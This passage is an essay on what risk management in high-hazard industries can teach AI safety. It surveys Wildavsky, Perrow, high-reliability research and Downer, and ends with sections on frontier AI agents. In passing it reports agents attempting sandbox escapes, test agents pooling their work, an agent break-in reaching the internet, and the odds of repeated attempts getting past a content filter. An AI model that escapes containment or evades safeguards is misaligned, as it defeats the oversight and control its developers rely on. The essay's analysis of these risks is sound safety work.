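Evaluators can count attempted escapes just as they count gas leaks or workplace injuries. The table compares the main cases. Its last column rates how strong the evidence is that each measure reduced incidents or their precursors, not the quality of the measure.

| Case | Origin | What people act on | Outcome measured | Comparison | Evidence of a reduction |
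|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore safety cases | Piper Alpha disaster | Advance analysis | Oil and gas leaks | Earlier years | Weak |
| Nimrod safety case | Military rule of 2002 | Advance analysis | One aircraft lost | None | None |
| US process-safety rules | Bhopal and US explosions | Advance analysis, near misses | Reported accidents | Earlier years | Weak |
| US pollution-planning laws | State laws | Advance analysis | Toxic releases | Plants in other states | Moderate |
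| Airline terrain warnings | Crashes worldwide | Past harm | Crashes into terrain | Aircraft without the system | Strong |
| US airline safety team overall | Crashes in 1994–1997 | Mostly past harm | Fatal accidents per departure | Earlier years, worldwide trend | Moderate |
| Airline safety management systems | Federal rule of 2015 | Precursors, advance analysis | None so far | None | Very weak |
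| Canadian railway safety management | Federal rule of 2001 | Advance analysis, inspections | One runaway train | None | None |
| Washington helicopter route | Required route reviews | Precursors | One collision | None | None |
| Certified workplace safety systems | Voluntary standard | Advance analysis | Injuries | Matched workplaces | Moderate |
| Random workplace inspections | High-hazard or high-injury lists | Past harm, present hazards | Injuries | Lottery | Fairly strong |
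| AI systems in press reports | Laws mostly not yet in force | Company monitoring | Compliance, not harm | Failures that outsiders found | None |
| OpenAI's safeguards on agents | July 2026 break-in | Past harm, precursors | Attempted intrusions | Same test without safeguards | Promising, self-reported |

The better ratings mostly go to measures against common harms, so a weak rating may only mean that disasters are rare. But the more successful measures (workplace inspections, pollution planning and the terrain warning) also dealt with hazards that people already understood and knew how to control. Writers on safety have long disagreed about how far anticipation can go beyond such hazards.

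### Wildavsky's case for resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, thought governments relied far too much on anticipation. In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he calls it "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to prevent dangers before they do damage, for example by banning certain drugs. He preferred resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to learn from them, such as an industry's ability to quickly develop drugs for new diseases. Safety cases are less centralised than anticipation as he describes it, because companies write their own.

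*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) reviews *Searching for Safety* (1988), in which Wildavsky made the full argument. Wildavsky starts from the premise that nobody can be certain what a new technology will do. He adds that safety and harm come from the same things, so a ban removes both. He also argues that a system can adapt to new dangers only if its parts are allowed to take risks. He therefore judges a policy by its net benefit rather than by whether it prevents all harm.

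Suppose a new drug would each year save 1,000 lives and kill 200 people through a side effect. A regulator who holds it back for three years of further tests prevents 600 deaths but allows 3,000. The 600 would have been visible, while few people would connect the 3,000 with the delay.

Wildavsky held to this view after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days later, Wildavsky (1979) argued that such mistakes show that risk is part of life. He did accept anticipation under strict conditions: "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". Short explains that people must be able to both predict the danger and know what to do about it. If they can do only one, Wildavsky would still lean towards resilience.

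Short replies that trial and error works less smoothly than this. People learn from a mistake only if someone notices it, and companies may have short-term reasons to hide one. He partly credits better public health to extensive monitoring, which governments might not have set up if they had no role in anticipating problems. The people who benefit from a trial are also often not the ones it harms, so even a policy with a large net benefit can be unfair.

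### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with two features will eventually have accidents that no one can foresee or prevent. The first feature is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable in such systems, not because they are common.

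This is because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts. If each pair has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of interacting dangerously, a dangerous interaction will happen about once every 20 years. A system with 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs, so it will happen about five times a year. An analyst can study every part but not every combination, and accidents can involve more than two parts.

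Extra safeguards can make this worse by adding parts. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) agree with Perrow about the danger, but they argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that he considered only one remedy, redundancy, meaning backup parts and procedures. Engineers can instead remove a hazardous material, simplify the design or separate the parts so that a failure can't spread. They also don't have to predict every accident, just as a shipbuilder can supply lifeboats without listing every way the ship might sink.

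This reply is convincing. The derail that MMA failed to use at Nantes, for example, would have stopped the train whatever had released the brakes. Perrow's theory also explains few of the accidents in the table. The Nimrod had a fuel pipe next to a hot duct, which an analyst could have seen without studying thousands of combinations.

### Organisations that seldom fail

Another group of researchers studied organisations that ran dangerous systems safely. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) covers flight operations on aircraft carriers, and related work covers American air traffic control and electricity grids. The researchers attributed this safety to leaders who valued safety as well as performance, staff who could make decisions on the spot within a shared culture, constant learning from errors, and backup people and equipment.

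Carriers were a reasonable place to look, because the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and only seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. But these totals cover naval aircraft in general, not just those on carriers, and aren't adjusted for the number of flights. Better equipment may also explain much of the fall.

Dulac and colleagues object to Roberts's proposed definition of high reliability, under which an organisation qualifies if it has avoided catastrophic failure on tens of thousands of occasions when it could have failed. A plant that could explode at any second but exploded only once a day would qualify, because it would avoid an explosion in 86,399 of the day's 86,400 seconds. The accident rate for a given amount of activity would be a better test.

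Their more important objection is that these organisations had unusually manageable systems, with stable technology that staff understood well. In peacetime, a carrier's crew could delay flights in bad weather without serious consequences. Air traffic controllers kept aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had over 3,000 waivers that allowed flights despite problems NASA hadn't fully resolved.

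The collision near Washington supports this objection. Air traffic control was one of the model organisations, but the helicopter route left too little space between aircraft for anyone to correct a mistake.

The original researchers also chose organisations with good records, so their work lacks the kind of comparison that Rosenthal and colleagues wanted for chemical plants. The later book *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the researchers studied subunits, which may not represent the whole organisation.

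### How airliners became reliable

Airlines had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one per million miles flown, according to John Downer's *Book Review* of a study of airline safety. The same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues that advance assessment explains much less of this improvement than the industry claims.

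Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* puts the average time between failures of an airliner's critical systems at more than a billion hours. No test could establish that in advance, because at the usual 5% significance level engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for more than 340 years. They have to rely instead on models and shorter tests, and the longer the period they want to cover, the more obscure the conditions they have to anticipate.

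A test can also rest on the same mistaken assumption as the design. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, gives the example of an Aloha Airlines 737 that lost a large part of its fuselage in flight in 1988. Manufacturing imperfections, a particular arrangement of rivets and salty air had combined to weaken the metal. Neither the designers nor the safety testers had tried those exact conditions. Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one that results from a reasonable but false belief about how a system works.

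Investigators can learn more from epistemic accidents than from Perrow's normal accidents. A normal accident may come from a freak combination, such as a stuck valve and a failed warning light, that may never recur, so they learn little from it. If an accident reveals that engineers have misunderstood metal fatigue, they can correct every similar aircraft. Downer thinks airliners became safe through decades of such corrections. This worked because manufacturers kept the basic design stable and passed up many attractive innovations, so lessons from one generation of aircraft still applied to the next.

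The best reply to Downer is that his argument is about extreme reliability, and many organisations have yet to achieve ordinary reliability. He accepts that analysis and oversight are vital, and describes the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines 737 as the kind of error that normal procedures should catch. The terrain warning also shows that a new device can sometimes make a mature technology much safer. But, largely as Downer argues, its designers knew exactly what to prevent because so many aircraft had already crashed that way.

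### Five conditions

These disagreements are easier to compare if we divide prevention into steps. In simplified form,

share of accidents prevented = f × a × c

where f is the share that analysts foresee, a is the share of those that someone acts on, and c is the share of actions that work. Suppose the values are 80%, 50% and 70%. The organisation then prevents 28% of accidents. Perfect foresight would raise this only to 35%, while acting on 90% of the foreseen accidents would raise it to about 50%.

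Perrow and Downer give reasons why f can't reach 100%, but a was the bigger problem in most of the cases in the table. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that in disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal, people usually knew about the hazards beforehand but didn't act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. Hindsight probably makes this pattern look stronger than it is.

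Anticipation should reduce incidents most when people know how the system fails and what would prevent it, as Wildavsky's conditions require. It should also work better when the design is stable enough for old lessons to apply to new equipment, and when precursors occur often enough to study and reducing them makes the accident less likely. Someone also needs the authority to stop or change the operation and a reason to use that authority.

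Measurable exposure is slightly different. Counting flights doesn't prevent a crash, but it helps an organisation decide which measures to keep.

### How AI compares

A narrow deployed system does one job, such as drafting medication lists for a hospital. A frontier agent is built on one of the most capable models and can do many. They meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Narrow deployed systems | Frontier agents |
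|---|---|---|
| Known failure modes | Largely met | Partly met |
| Stable designs | Met if the operator controls updates | Not met |
| Informative precursors | Met if someone checks the output | Plentiful, but with an unproven link to disaster |
| Measurable exposure | Possible, but seldom public | Possible, but seldom public |
| Authority and incentive to act | Varies by operator | Authority mostly within the developer, mixed incentives |

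People know a good deal about how narrow systems fail, but they can still miss an important case. Kroll and colleagues describe software that American health care providers used to identify high-risk patients. It used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. Because Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, the software underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure would cause it. An analyst who knows about this case can now check every similar system for the same problem.

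Analysts can foresee the failures of frontier agents only in general terms. For example, OpenAI had foreseen an escape from the sandbox, but not hundreds of test agents pooling their work. Agents can also do so many things that it is much harder to list all the ways they might fail.

A hospital can use the same version of its tool for a year if the supplier allows it, but frontier developers have nothing like the stable design that Downer describes. OpenAI's leading model was due to change twice between July and October 2026. Developers can gain experience quickly by running tens of thousands of agents at once, but part of that experience loses its value with each new model. A million successful tests of safeguards on one model would be weaker evidence that they will work on another model that is better at getting around them.

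Observable precursors are the condition that looks most encouraging for AI. A hospital's pharmacists can check a sample of medication lists for errors, and a frontier developer can search millions of transcripts for a model's attempts to escape. A serious error on a medication list is one step away from harming a patient, but nobody knows how closely escape attempts track the risk of a catastrophe, and some dangerous behaviour might not involve an escape. Kroll and colleagues also warn against treating a good benchmark score as evidence of safety, because a model can pass every test and still cause harm when it interacts with people and other software.

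Operators and developers can log every use of an AI system, but the public rarely sees the usage figures. This is partly why the study of 480 AI incidents couldn't show whether monitoring prevented harm.

Authority to act is the condition that AI most needs outside help to meet. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In the older industries, governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, developers must show that their products are safe enough, and outside inspectors check. AI developers mainly govern themselves. A hospital can at least stop using a faulty AI tool, but its managers may not know about the fault.

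OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a developer sometimes acts. But a developer's incentive to act weakens when the possible damage exceeds what it could pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to reject a $1 billion safeguard, even one that would remove the whole risk.

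The law puts some pressure on AI developers in the United States. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found the owners at fault, even though tugboats commonly went without one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court might similarly expect an AI developer to follow a voluntary safety standard that its competitors ignore. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and it can't recover more than the company and its insurers can pay.

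### Does risk management transfer to AI?

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so unlike earlier technology that engineers must reinvent safety. They recommend senior safety staff, honest reviews of near misses, and rewards for persistent critics. These recommendations concern organisations more than machines, so the differences between software and a chemical plant affect them less. The failure to connect OpenAI's May warnings with its July outage supports this view, since a railway or refinery could have made the same mistake.

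AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) lists four ways AI risks stand out from those in other industries: they change quickly, some come from adversaries, they are very broad, and much of the harm falls on society rather than on the developer. No other single industry faces all four, but each appears in at least one. Banks deal with fast-moving risks by giving one person responsibility for each kind and having these people meet regularly. Cybersecurity teams analyse attackers as well as defences. Large companies use internal and external auditors for broad risks, and environmental assessors weigh many kinds of harm to the public.

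Adversaries are the best reason not to apply risk calculations from high-hazard industries directly to AI. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests. An attacker who tries 1,000 versions of a request has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999^1000), if the attempts are independent, and can then reuse any version that works. Attackers search for weak points in a defense, while corrosion in a pipe doesn't adapt to the inspection schedule, so an analyst who treats an attack as a random failure will greatly underestimate the danger.

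Kierans and colleagues describe three positions in this debate. Some writers would apply existing control systems to frontier AI with minor changes. Others have tested hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine-learning projects, and found that they reveal hazards but need to be combined with continuous monitoring after release. Kierans and colleagues prefer to choose different tools for different kinds of harm, which seems right because there are so many kinds.

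The most ambitious comparison is with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, is hard to detect, involves many private companies and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful. For example, if a nuclear policy worked because inspectors could measure uranium, people who want to copy it for AI know to ask what they could measure in AI.

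Downer (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding in *Rational Accidents* that aviation's practices transfer to other technologies much less readily than people believe. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a method can transfer even if its success rate doesn't. An AI company can analyze hazards and review its near misses as an airline does, but copying aviation's paperwork won't give it aviation's accident rate. Similarly, the 9% fall in injuries after workplace inspections involved familiar hazards with known remedies, so it can't be used to predict results for frontier agents.

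### When the first accident can't be undone

One argument for acting early doesn't depend on past incident rates. Learning from an accident is useful only if people survive it and can still change course. Even Wildavsky had written about this exception in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), which says that when the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe, we would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". Short raises a similar objection to *Searching for Safety*, warning that environmental damage might reach a point where recovery is impossible.

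Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that a technology has a serious hidden fault. Correcting it would cost $100 million, either now or after the first accident. If that accident would do $1 billion in damage, waiting has an expected cost of $55 million (5% of $1.1 billion), so waiting is cheaper. If it would do $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $50 billion. Acting now is worthwhile even if the correction has only a 1% chance of working, because it prevents $500 million of expected damage. The decision to act in the second case doesn't require an accident record, which would come too late to prevent the damage.

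The argument depends on the 5% and the 1%, and neither can be taken from any record. People could justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster and giving it a small chance, so they should at least have to describe a plausible way for it to happen, as OpenAI's framework requires. Precaution can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die while a regulator delays a useful drug.

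Kroll and colleagues object to the whole approach. They reject questions about hypothetical future AI, especially when these draw attention away from how harm arises in real systems. Their warning about priorities is fair, but it doesn't answer the argument for anticipation, because a system can be dangerous before it has a track record. The two priorities also conflict less in practice, since monitoring and the authority to stop a system help against both present and future harms.

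If, as Downer argues, advance assessment can't establish extreme reliability, a developer who knows that a disaster would be irreversible still can't be sure they have prevented it. This favours measures that work without a correct prediction, such as isolating a system, limiting what it can reach, or not building it. Wildavsky's advice to "sample the unknown in small doses" also supports such measures, provided that a small trial can do only limited harm.

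Some trials don't meet that condition. In the late 1990s a German company altered a common bacterium so that it would turn plant waste into alcohol. Researchers in Oregon added it to soil containing wheat, and the plants died within two weeks (Downer, 2019). The lead researcher later said that American regulators had missed the danger because their first tests used sterile soil. Critics disputed how serious the threat was, and she withdrew her claim that the regulators had formally approved field trials. But if the bacterium could have spread between fields, even a tiny trial might have been impossible to reverse.

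AI agents raise the same problem when they can reach the internet, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Releasing a model to a few customers at first doesn't keep the trial small if an agent can get out of the test environment.
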